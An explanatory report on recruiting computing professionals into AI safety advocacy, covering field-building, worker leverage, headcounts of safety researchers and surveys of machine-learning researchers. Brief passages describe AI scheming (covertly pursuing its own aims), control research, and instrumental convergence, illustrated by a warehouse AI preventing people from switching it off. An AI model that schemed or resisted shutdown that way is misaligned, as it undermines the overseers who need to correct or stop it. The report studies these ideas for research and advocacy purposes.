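# Which computing communities could take up AI safety advocacy, and how field-building could widen participation

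## Why people in computing are thought to be the natural audience

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers in the field test what a model can do, study how it arrives at its outputs and look for ways to supervise it. A growing number of people also propose laws and company rules. People disagree about how broad the field should be. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that it includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. They also give evidence that many researchers and organisations use the term only for catastrophic risks from future systems. Most writing on whom to recruit follows this narrower usage and deals mainly with harm from advanced systems that people fail to control. The most extreme case is existential risk, which means human extinction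 or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. AI ethics is research and advocacy on the present social harms of AI, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. AI security means protecting AI systems from attackers, and protecting other systems from attacks carried out with or by AI. These labels have practical effects because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, the borders of a discipline influence who collaborates with whom and whose expertise counts in political debate.

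Field-building means recruiting, training, funding and connecting people so that a field grows. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that over the past decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars, through grants and nonprofit groups, persuading elite institutions that existential risk from AI deserved their attention. The people this money drew in went on to work in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the US federal government. According to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, much of the early money and talent came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good.

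### What a recruit might do

Someone who joins the field can do research, for example on how a person could supervise a model that knows more than they do. One proposal is debate, in which a second AI system challenges the model's answer in front of a human judge. Researchers hope that judging the exchange is easier than judging the answer itself.

Advocacy means trying to change what companies, governments or colleagues do. Much of it happens inside a profession or workplace, where colleagues and employers already know the advocate. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes how, in April 2018, fifty signatories vowed to boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon stated that it would not work on such weapons, so the campaign succeeded without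 anyone needing to persuade the public.

Public campaigning addresses strangers and requires media skills. The campaign group ControlAI, for example, sponsored an episode of the YouTube programme SciShow that drew 1.8 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

"Getting people into AI safety" can mean recruiting researchers or recruiting advocates, and advocates disagree about which the field lacks. A gifted researcher may be a poor campaigner, and an engineer who has never published anything may be very influential in arguments within her own company. The online essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives the essayist's own estimate of about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in the United States, and attributes the imbalance partly to the higher status of research.

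### The argument, premise by premise

Several authors each make part of the case for directing effort to people in computing first. The combined argument is that these people understand AI systems and are therefore more likely to take the risks seriously, that they have leverage over what companies build, and that outsiders believe them.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) supports the claim about understanding, describing machine-learning researchers as well placed to spot new risks and develop technical solutions because they are close to the technology. IPS Journal's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it too* extends the claim to employees who organise at work, and holds that they can see risks before regulators, lawmakers or the public. This is close to obvious for the few people who train the most capable models, but much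 less so for a developer who maintains payroll software and has never trained a model. The claim would be weaker if ordinary programmers were found to describe the abilities and failures of current systems no better than well-read laypeople do, or if the gravest risks depended mainly on politics, economics or war, which a computing degree does not teach.

The step from understanding to concern is less certain. There is some evidence that concern does not rise with technical knowledge, and some that outsiders reach the same concern with less effort. Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2019 and found that most wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, but that researchers rated the alignment of AI with human values as less important than the American public did. *The social alignment problem*, another online essay, claims that people outside the technology industry accept the danger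 almost at once because they have absorbed it from films. That claim rests on conversations that enthusiasts chose to have, and someone who agrees with a friend over dinner may not be willing to write to a legislator. According to a paper on changing public opinion, summarised in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, persuasion, or giving someone new beliefs, works very badly on people who know the subject well. Framing, which changes the weight they give to beliefs they already hold, works better. If that holds for AI, the people who understand it best are the hardest to move by argument, and advocates would do better to start from convictions those people already have, such as a security engineer's distrust of untested software.

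Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a January 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, states the third premise, leverage, most confidently. It is about staff at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. An accomplished technologist once told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number has since grown, but standout researchers can still command $5 million or more a year, and losing them could be fatal to a company. The author argues that staff can therefore do things that are rare elsewhere in Silicon Valley, such as pushing back against military contracts, writing open letters and even forcing a board to reinstate a chief executive it has dismissed. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, reasoned the same way in a 2019 interview that Belfield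 quotes, saying that there were too few researchers to go round, so each had a lot of power.

The commentary also concedes that probably no single employee can stop the release of a model, that executives control the budgets, and that when people resign in frustration, others take their places, often with similar ideas. A company that lost its objectors and still released the same product on the same date would be clear evidence against the premise.

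Scarcity is also a reason to avoid a broad appeal to "computing". A commenter in an earlier online discussion, *Convince programmers to refuse to work on risky AGI projects*, thought the plan would fail if it required convincing more than about 100,000 programmers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Estimates of the world's AI talent in Belfield's paper run from 22,400 to 300,000, depending on who counts, so the commenter's limit falls within that range.

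The commentator Anton Leicht, interviewed by Transformer, counts expert standing among the AI safety community's strongest assets and fears that a badly run popular movement would squander it. But the same article quotes an organiser who finds that most people outside Silicon Valley and Washington have never heard of the community. If so, its credentials do little to persuade them. The premise that people in computing are credible advocates would be false if lawmakers and voters heard from them but discounted them as interested parties.

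Even if all four premises hold, they don't show that advocates should approach people in computing first. For that, an hour spent on someone in computing must also do more than an hour spent on a legislator or a voter. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* takes the opposite view. Its author estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a single serious conversation about catastrophic risk. If this is true, a first conversation with them would take little effort and be valuable. Transformer's article argues that customers, workers, investors and voters have the most leverage over large corporations. That list includes workers, but the article expressly excludes researchers who write papers on alignment. These are estimates and political judgements, and a record of what the same money and effort achieve with each audience would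 be stronger evidence.

### Influence through expertise

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, examined the premises about leverage and credibility more systematically. He studied activism between 2013 and 2019 by what he called the AI community, a loose grouping of researchers, engineers, students, campaigners and some other technology workers. He focused mainly on corporate and academic laboratories in the United States and Europe. Members of this community had campaigned against autonomous weapons, promoted ethics and safety, and organised against their employers' decisions. Belfield used one framework from international relations and another from labour economics to examine why some of this activism had worked and whether it would continue to work.

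The first concerns epistemic communities, which are networks of experts who share a policy aim, standards of evidence and beliefs about causes. The political scientist Claire Dunlop explains that such a network gains influence when an issue is technically complex and uncertain, because the people who produce the knowledge can state what causes what and so frame the problem for everyone who later debates it. A standard example is the group of American arms-control experts whose ideas shaped the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles.

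Belfield took his conditions for success from *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013), in which Cross condensed the findings of many other scholars into five groups.

- **An uncertain and salient issue.** Governments listen to experts when a problem is new or complex and politically pressing. Belfield thought that AI qualified. He expected the novelty to wear off and the complexity to remain.
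- **Access to decision-makers.** The experts need to reach the people at the top, and to anticipate what other parties will want. The AI community had access to both executives and politicians, and Belfield saw no sign of their interest flagging.
- **Policy field coherence.** Experts do better where there are respected numbers, where the issue concerns natural systems more than social ones, and where their aims fit the norms of existing institutions. Belfield pointed to measurements of bias and error in machine-learning systems.
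- **An early or technocratic phase.** It is easier to influence the terms of a debate than the final decision. An open letter of 2015, which more than 8,000 people signed, called for safe and beneficial AI at a time when few governments had a position. Belfield expected later activists to find the terms more settled.
- **A credible and cohesive coalition.** The experts should share professional norms and status, and be more united than their rivals. Belfield judged the AI community fairly united but doubted that this would last, above all on military work.

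Belfield's case is weakest on policy field coherence. Cross's summary refers to "natural systems" and gives the environment as the example, but Belfield writes "technical systems". AI fits his wording better than Cross's, because companies make AI systems and people use them, and much of the harm arises in that use. Numbers are also hard to get. Belfield conceded that nobody would have data on the humanitarian effects of autonomous weapons until armies used them. The gap is wider for existential risk, because the data would come from the event that everybody wants to avoid.

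Cross adds her own hypothesis that a more cohesive epistemic community will have more influence, because a group whose members say the same thing appears to have reached a reasoned consensus. She also reports a criticism, made by both James Sebenius and Dunlop, that experts ultimately cannot avoid political activism and so come to rely on bargaining like everyone else. If they are right, an advocate needs to know what experts can bargain with.

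### Influence through work

Bargaining power is the ability to impose losses on the other side for refusing to agree, and to withstand one's own. *The Relative Bargaining Power of Employers and Unions*, by Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, applies this idea to strikes, which cost the employer sales and the strikers wages. The side that can hold out longer tends to get its terms, and the paper lists five factors that determine which side that is.

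The first factor is the nature of the product. A tyre factory can build up stock before a strike, but a dairy cannot because milk spoils. Belfield thought the big technology companies were more like the dairy, since online services need constant upkeep. He added that a company that sells to consumers, such as Google, has more to fear from bad publicity than one that depends on a few large clients, such as Palantir. The second factor is the technology of production, because an employer can break a strike if managers and easily found replacements can do the work. Belfield thought this favoured employees at AI laboratories, which depend on rare skills. Salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 for AI specialists with little or no industry experience suggested that general economic conditions, meaning demand for the product and the supply of replacement workers, also favoured employees.

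The structure of bargaining did not favour employees. A large union can outlast a small employer, but few technology workers belong to a union, and many have signed non-disclosure agreements that limit what they can say even after they leave. The last factor is whether employees will stay committed to collective action when the dispute starts to hurt. Belfield cited a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

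By this count four of the five factors favoured employees, which seemed to fit a well-known success, Google's decision not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that thousands of its employees had opposed. There are reasons to be cautious about this score. The model describes disputes over wages, which a company can usually settle with money. A company that believes its future depends on a particular AI system will accept much greater losses from a dispute before it abandons the system. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis themselves argue that information technology has moved power towards management, because employers can send any digital work to qualified people elsewhere in the world. That includes software, so only rare skill protects the people who write it. American labour law also withholds the right to organise from supervisors and managers, and the courts read those exceptions broadly enough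 to include many professionals. The senior people whose departure would hurt a company most may therefore have the least legal protection if they organise.

In an appendix, Belfield tries a third approach, which treats employees as veto players, meaning actors who must agree before the status quo can change. Military AI in the United States had three veto players: the government, company managers and employees. The government and managers wanted to collaborate but a large group of employees did not, so most of the AI community continued to keep away from autonomous weapons. This reasoning transfers badly to the risks of advanced AI, because the status quo at a frontier company is that development continues. Employees who object have to stop something already under way, so withholding their agreement is not enough.

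Belfield thought that the community's opportunity for influence might be shrinking as the issue grew familiar and more partisan, but that it was unlikely to disappear, because AI would remain complex and breakthroughs would keep raising new policy problems. He left open whether the supply of trained people would catch up with demand. More students were enrolling, which would weaken each worker's bargaining position unless companies' demand grew as fast. He also left open whether the community would stay cohesive. The activists of the 2010s had gone to the same small conferences for years, and newcomers to a much larger field might not share their outlook, though university courses in AI ethics could counter this.

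Five years later, the pay packages in the Brookings commentary suggested that demand for the very top workers had outrun supply. Workers below that level have less leverage. IPS Journal reports that some of those now organising fear AI will take their jobs. Threatening to resign puts little pressure on an employer who already hopes to do without them.

### Five criteria for comparing communities

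People in computing work in professions that differ on nearly every point above, so the argument needs to be tested separately for each community. The premises and Belfield's frameworks suggest five criteria for this.

| Criterion | What to ask of a community | Where the criterion comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Do its members know how current AI systems work and how they fail? | The first premise; the expertise that defines an epistemic community |
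| Concern | Do they take the risks seriously, and enough to act together? | The second premise; cohesion; commitment to collective action |
| Leverage | Can they change a decision in a company or a government? | The third premise; access to decision-makers; scarce skills |
| Credibility | Do outsiders believe them? | The fourth premise; professional status |
| Freedom to speak | Can they object in public without losing a job or breaking a contract? | The structure of bargaining |

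This list of criteria was chosen for this comparison, and neither Belfield nor the scholars he draws on propose it. It leaves out conditions that are the same for every community, such as how uncertain the issue is or how far the policy debate has advanced. Freedom to speak matches none of the four premises, but the original argument rests on the unstated assumption that people who are worried and powerful will be able to voice their concerns. In practice the criteria can conflict, since a job that gives an employee leverage often comes with a contract that prevents her from speaking out.

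### Interest and pride

People who are close to a technology usually have a stake in it. The Brookings commentary argues that employees have less incentive than their bosses to maximise the value of company stock, and so may be more willing to make sacrifices for their values. It also acknowledges that the difference between worker and owner in these companies is a matter of degree, and a researcher paid $5 million a year is partway to being an owner. Money is only part of the stake. The technology workers interviewed for Berliner Gazette's *Tech Workers Against Big Tech?* described the fun of tinkering and their awe at taking part in groundbreaking developments. They disdained repetitive tasks and believed these can and should be automated. People with that outlook may hear a warning about AI as criticism of work they love.

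Such a person may understate the risks, in which case her knowledge does not produce the concern the argument predicts. Even if she is sincerely worried, outsiders may suspect an ulterior motive. Cross holds that experts keep their authority only while their policy goals derive from what they know. She also reports the political scientist Ronald Krebs's objection that members of epistemic communities may just be pursuing their own professional interests.

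Concern can also lead people to build the technology they fear. OpenAI was founded partly out of worry about existential risk, according to Transformer, and some of those who left it to start Anthropic said they wanted to build AI with different values on safety. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, compared the situation to one in which people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. If an advocate persuades a talented engineer that AI is dangerous, the engineer may join the race to build it instead of campaigning against it.

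This objection does not apply equally across computing. A university researcher who owns no shares in an AI company, or a security specialist whose job is to find faults in other people's systems, has less to lose from bad news about AI than an employee of a frontier company. The objection is most serious for those employees, who also have the most direct influence over what their companies build.

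## Who works on AI safety now

### Counting heads

The most widely circulated figures come from Stephen McAleese, who lists organisations and estimates how many people work at each. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) gives about 300 full-time technical researchers and 100 people in non-technical work such as policy. His update, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), gives about 600 technical workers and 500 others, or 1,100 in all. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their week on AI safety count as one.

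McAleese found organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool. He then checked each one's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and made what he calls an intuitive guess at the number of people. The first version of the update lists 620 people at 68 active technical organisations and 489 at 45 non-technical ones. The version on LessWrong, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, lists 604 people at technical organisations and 500 at non-technical ones. LessWrong is the main forum of the "rationalist" community, which grew up around improving human reasoning.

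Readers said the count was too high in some places and too low in others. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which the list credits with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to the risks of very advanced AI. An academic who works on technical safety made the more serious objection that the post counts people at AI safety organisations and misses the many who do such research elsewhere without using the label. He suggested looking first at Chinese research institutes. McAleese accepted the point about unlabelled work, and in a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* he suspects that academic safety work has grown faster than the new organisations have.

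Another reader noticed that McAleese had raised his estimate of the number of technical researchers in 2016 from fewer than 50, in his 2022 count, to more than 100 in his 2025 count. The reader reckoned that if McAleese is still missing people at the same rate, the current number is 50 to 100% higher than his count, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers instead of 600. McAleese replied that part of the change came from his method. In his old model each organisation started with one person and grew, whereas in the new one it has today's staff from the year it was founded, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010.

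That shortcut also makes his growth rate of 21% a year for technical staff too low, because it counts too many people in the early years. His two headline figures imply about 26% a year between 2022 and 2025, though some of that growth may come from better searching. The fivefold rise in non-technical staff is even harder to interpret. Some of it is real, because the European AI Office, where he counts 50 people, opened in 2024. But the list also includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which work largely on AI ethics. Whether they belong there depends on how AI safety is defined, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe as a matter of dispute.

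Estimates of how many people work on AI safety are uncertain. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, from January 2023, combined three separate counts. The one based on McAleese's list gave a 90% confidence interval of 110 to 552 technical workers.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. Olson (2026), a columnist, guessed in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, but this was a rough estimate of staffing at AI companies. By another estimate, research fellowships alone will produce 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, so any headcount will soon be out of date. The safest reading is that organisations devoted to AI safety employed roughly 1,100 people in late 2025 and that more people did such work elsewhere, though nobody has measured how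 many.

### Employers, countries and gender

McAleese's list is more useful for showing where AI safety researchers work than how many there are. In the first version, about 90 of the 620 technical workers are at four frontier companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta) and roughly 130 are in university groups. Most of the rest work at non-profits, start-ups and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The company figures are probably low. McAleese tried to count only full-time safety teams, and one reader believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 members, compared with McAleese's figure of 30.

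He classifies only 79 people as working in advocacy, at groups such as Pause AI and ControlAI, or about one for every eight technical researchers. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives a lower ratio for the United States, 3.6 researchers to one advocate. The difference may be due to classification, since some of the 223 people he lists under governance presumably also press governments to act.

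Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field highly concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. On McAleese's list, the three entries with China, Beijing or Peking in their names account for 25 people, about 2% of the total. Given how he searched, this share reflects what an English-speaking researcher can find as much as how much safety work China does.

There is no good figure for the gender balance of people working on AI safety. Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of effective altruism, drew on two decades in Silicon Valley when she wrote *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022). She called the movement "an overwhelmingly white male group" based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley. She was describing effective altruists, and many people who now work on AI safety are not effective altruists.

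### Papers as a second measure

Counting papers catches some of the academics whom a list of organisations misses. Gros, Devanbu and Yu (2023), in *AI Safety Subproblems for Software Engineering Researchers*, wanted to know how often software engineering researchers discussed the long-term safety of AI. They looked for works cited by several surveys of the subject and chose 44 as foundational, the earliest from 1960. They treated any paper that cited at least one of the 44 as having considered the subject. They found 6,565 such papers dated between 2012 and March 2023, about half of them preprints or work with no identified venue.

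| Venues | Papers citing a foundational work | All papers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, KDD) | 225 | 24,731 | 0.91% |
| General AI (AAAI, IJCAI) | 87 | 17,906 | 0.49% |
| Language processing (ACL, EMNLP, NAACL) | 40 | 15,561 | 0.26% |
| Computer vision (CVPR, ECCV, ICCV) | 17 | 21,192 | 0.08% |
| Software engineering (ICSE, FSE, ASE, ISSTA) | 4 | 7,744 | 0.05% |
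| Programming languages (PLDI, POPL, ICFP, OOPSLA) | 0 | 1,550 | 0% |

A machine-learning paper was therefore about 18 times as likely as a software engineering paper to cite one of the 44 works. The count of four should be three, because the database had filed a journal article under a conference. Programming languages had no hits in 1,550 papers. That many papers would contain about 14 hits at the machine-learning rate, but fewer than one at the software engineering rate. The zero is therefore evidence that programming languages papers cite these works less often than machine-learning papers do, but not that they cite them less often than software engineering papers do.

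Software engineering researchers had taken up AI but not the literature on its long-term safety. By the same paper's estimate, 33% of papers at their main conferences in 2022 mentioned AI in the title or abstract, up from 4% in 2012.

The measure is crude, though, because a paper can cite a foundational work in passing or to reject it. It also misses a lot of safety-motivated research on robustness and interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs) that never cites the long-term literature, as Gros and colleagues acknowledge.

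A 2026 count avoids the problem with citations but introduces another. It used a language model to classify every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, as about AI safety or not, based on its title and abstract. The model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. The pooled share for 2019 to 2023 is 0.95%, close to the 0.91% in the table, which is mildly reassuring because the two counts use such different methods.

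Researchers can work on safety topics without worrying about catastrophe, so the steep rise since 2023 doesn't mean that one in twelve machine-learning researchers now has that worry. Interpretability is the largest category, with 657 papers, and someone can study the inside of a model out of curiosity or to make a better product. Control, meaning ways to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its users, had only nine papers in eight years. The compilers also warn that the line between safety and neighbouring topics, such as stopping models from making things up, is fuzzy. The count covers only machine learning, so it can't show whether software engineers or programming-language researchers have also taken up safety work.

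### How people got in

For most of its history, the field recruited outside the usual university channels. Transformer traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years ago and whose essays and Harry Potter fan fiction drew in many of today's prominent researchers. Established academics came later. In 2003, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised one of the field's best-known thought experiments, about a machine that destroys everything to make paperclips. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016.

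A 2023 survey asked 329 people an open-ended question about what had influenced them. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, 25% put a university group among their top four influences and 20% named 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity that grew out of effective altruism. Effective altruism conferences came next at 12%, then Yudkowsky's writing at 11%. LessWrong and Bostrom's writing each got 4%. Student groups and careers advisers apparently influenced more people than the well-known writing did, although people may have found the writing through the groups. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by 80,000 Hours, lists fellowships and invitation-only events as other usual routes into the field.

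These routes favour the young and the technically trained. They were not designed for people like a 45-year-old software engineer with a family and no student society to join. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, who has studied the AI safety community, said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, that its recruits had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics.

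### What the leaders believe

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs a small, invitation-only meeting called the Summit on Existential Security. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more. Some respondents separated the two outcomes, including one who put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

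The leaders also expected very capable AI soon. Their median date for an even chance that AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy was 2033, and the middle half of answers fell between 2031 and 2036. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, the middle half of answers to a comparable question ranged from about 2045 to after 2120. That question asked about full automation, a higher bar, but the difference in wording is unlikely to explain a gap of decades. In a forecasting tournament of subject experts and skilled forecasters, estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. The leaders' median risk estimate was towards the top of that range, although they were answering a broader question.

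Selection explains a good part of the difference. People who think the danger is small or distant rarely lead organisations that exist to reduce it, as the organisers acknowledged. A researcher commenting on the results estimated that the guest list represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He added that widely read memos had urged attendees to prioritise the risk of a group of humans using AI to take over. That risk drew the most support for extra resources, with 43 of the 59 in favour. The organisers answered that attendees' own votes had made those memos prominent, and that many attendees had probably filled in the survey before reading them.

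When asked which kinds of work most needed significantly more resources, attendees put advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy at the top. Technical safety research ranked tenth of 14, chosen by 15%. These attendees came up largely through technical research, in a field that employs about eight technical researchers for each advocate, yet they think additional resources should mostly go to other work. Because most of them know research best, their answer is harder to dismiss as self-interest than a vote for more research would have been.

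### A closed circle?

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) is the fullest outside account of how this community works. Ahmed and four colleagues began the work at Princeton in 2022 by looking at grants from the FTX Future Fund, the short-lived foundation of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. They asked who was receiving money for AI safety and how those people produced knowledge. The article, published in the journal First Monday, analyses forecasts of AI progress, safety research, prize competitions, and community-building through web forums and careers advice. The same team ran a companion project on how people who work on alignment do their jobs, according to Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre.

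The article argues that recruiting and research sustain each other. A student joins a group, reads the canonical books, takes a job at a technology company and posts on the forums that recruited her, where the next student finds her work. Members then take the ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. The article calls these people an "epistemic community" because they share values and methods of producing knowledge. Its definition is looser than the one Belfield borrowed, which also requires a common policy aim.

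Ahmed said more bluntly on Overthink that researchers make speculative claims on forums without peer review, and that urgency leads them to build on each other's work very quickly. The community's donors have paid for its own think tanks and pollsters, and the pollsters' surveys reach the press and policymakers as evidence of public fear. She thought the community was using these institutions as others always had, not corrupting them.

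The study shows how the circle works but doesn't measure how much of the field belongs to it. All four sites are places where the community is most visible, so the study would miss a safety researcher who never reads the forums. There is also a tension in Ahmed's account of the community's influence. She says the ideas would not have reached the public without philanthropic money, but she also names the release of ChatGPT as the main event that made sceptics start to worry.

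The article has drawn few direct replies. On LessWrong it received three short comments, mostly about how hard the introduction was to read. Other sources offer more substantial answers. Worry about machines escaping control is much older than effective altruism, and Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* finds it in a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* credits films with spreading the idea, as *The social alignment problem* does, and doubts that the safety movement has clearly improved the course of AI. If he is right, the community has less power than both its critics and its admirers suppose. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, does find signs of influence in a US Senate roadmap that has a section on safeguarding against AI risks.

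The article's publication venue also complicates the complaint about peer review. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the editors of the journal issue in which it appeared, who argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists constrain what mainstream computer science publications can print. If they are right, researchers who criticize AI companies have a reason to publish elsewhere.

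### Speed, scrutiny and allies

People inside the field mostly defend its separateness by pointing to speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Working with people they already trust also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a small team, said he has to vet a stranger from the internet but can just message someone he knows. Peer review in computer science is often poor anyway, with overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT.

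There was also little AI safety work in universities to join. Until quite recently most academics regarded the field as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal. Waiting for universities to take an interest would have delayed researchers by a decade.

The field's insularity most visibly harms the research itself. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer how a model works, ignore mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods. A paper on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims, compares research on it to the study of ape language 50 years ago, when eager researchers saw what they hoped to see. It notes that most of the papers claiming to find such behaviour came from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expect very powerful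 AI soon.

Dependence on one donor makes disagreement riskier. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which reported the figure. Two researchers in the community who wrote a critique of existential risk studies said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it, and that people had argued about whether funders would stop supporting them and their institutions.

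Speed is the weaker of the two arguments for publishing outside the usual academic venues. Nearly all machine-learning researchers now post preprints before review, so a safety researcher can publish just as fast without using a separate forum. When Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they avoided the usual venues, they told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Of these reasons, only being too busy is related to speed. The others are what one would expect from a group that no longer needs outsiders, and they are a poor basis for winning over computing professionals who have never heard of the group.

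Academic hostility was a good reason for AI safety to stay separate from academia in 2010, but it is a much weaker one now. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. Separation is also a political disadvantage, because most Americans trust scientists to act in the public interest, and a field that skips peer review and credentials gives up some of that trust. Transformer has argued that the technical community raised the alarm before building a coalition broad enough to turn public anxiety and anger into political action.

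AI safety research has grown beyond the community that founded it. In the 2026 paper count, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had links to a listed safety organisation, training programme or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 papers that could be retrieved from 2026. The count missed an estimated tenth of affiliations, which would barely change the result. Hundreds of researchers now publish on safety without visible ties to the founding community, and an advocate looking for allies in computing could start with them.

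## Academic machine-learning researchers

Surveying researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences is an obvious way to test the premise that understanding AI leads to concern about it. Several teams have done this, and the best-known results seem to conflict. In one series of surveys, the median researcher gives AI at least a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something comparably bad. In another survey, only about one researcher in thirty named existential risk as their greatest worry.

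A researcher may understand how a model learns from data without knowing the arguments for expecting advanced systems to escape human control. A paper at a leading conference is good evidence of technical knowledge, but not of familiarity with those arguments.

### Familiarity with the arguments

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) measured both kinds of knowledge. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Severin Field, a fellow of ERA, a Cambridge AI safety research programme, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference. He asked the 111 who took part to rate nine statements about AI and say how well they knew eight technical terms.

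Among respondents, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", while 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". These figures add up to 120%, so at least one respondent in five agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since someone can find the warnings exaggerated and still want competent people to look into them. The 77% therefore reflects goodwill towards safety work more than alarm about the risks. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, and 42% thought AGI was too far off to be worth worrying about.

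Most respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. In the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, compared with 70% among academics. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. For example, a system whose only goal is to run a warehouse has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't run the warehouse once it is off. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share of respondents who had heard of the term. That is the share who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it, and about 16% more knew a little.

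However, at least 14% of the same respondents accepted something like instrumental convergence without knowing the term. About half (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, but only 37% knew even a little about the term. Many were also unfamiliar with terms from their own field. Empirical risk minimisation, the textbook account of training a model by reducing its average error on examples, was new or nearly new to 43%.

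### From knowledge to concern

Respondents who knew the safety terms were less dismissive of the risks. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than people. Of those who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to disagree more that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it.

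The influence could equally run the other way, because people who are already worried have a reason to read about AI safety. A handful of safety researchers may also account for much of the link, since they know the vocabulary from their work and many presumably chose that work because they worried about AI. Field puts them at 9.3% of his sample, which would be ten people out of 111. But his percentages for each career only correspond to whole numbers of people if 86 answered that question, in which case eight were safety researchers, and their average ratings of the statements fit a group of seven. Most came from the fellowship that Field attended.

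The seven gave the statement about turning AI off an average rating of 1.29 out of 5, so low that none of them can have agreed with it. If all seven knew the term "scalable oversight", leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%. A gap would remain, but it would depend on the answers of fewer than twenty people.

Greater knowledge of machine learning itself was not linked to greater concern, and the most concerned respondents were, if anything, slightly less familiar with the machine-learning terms.

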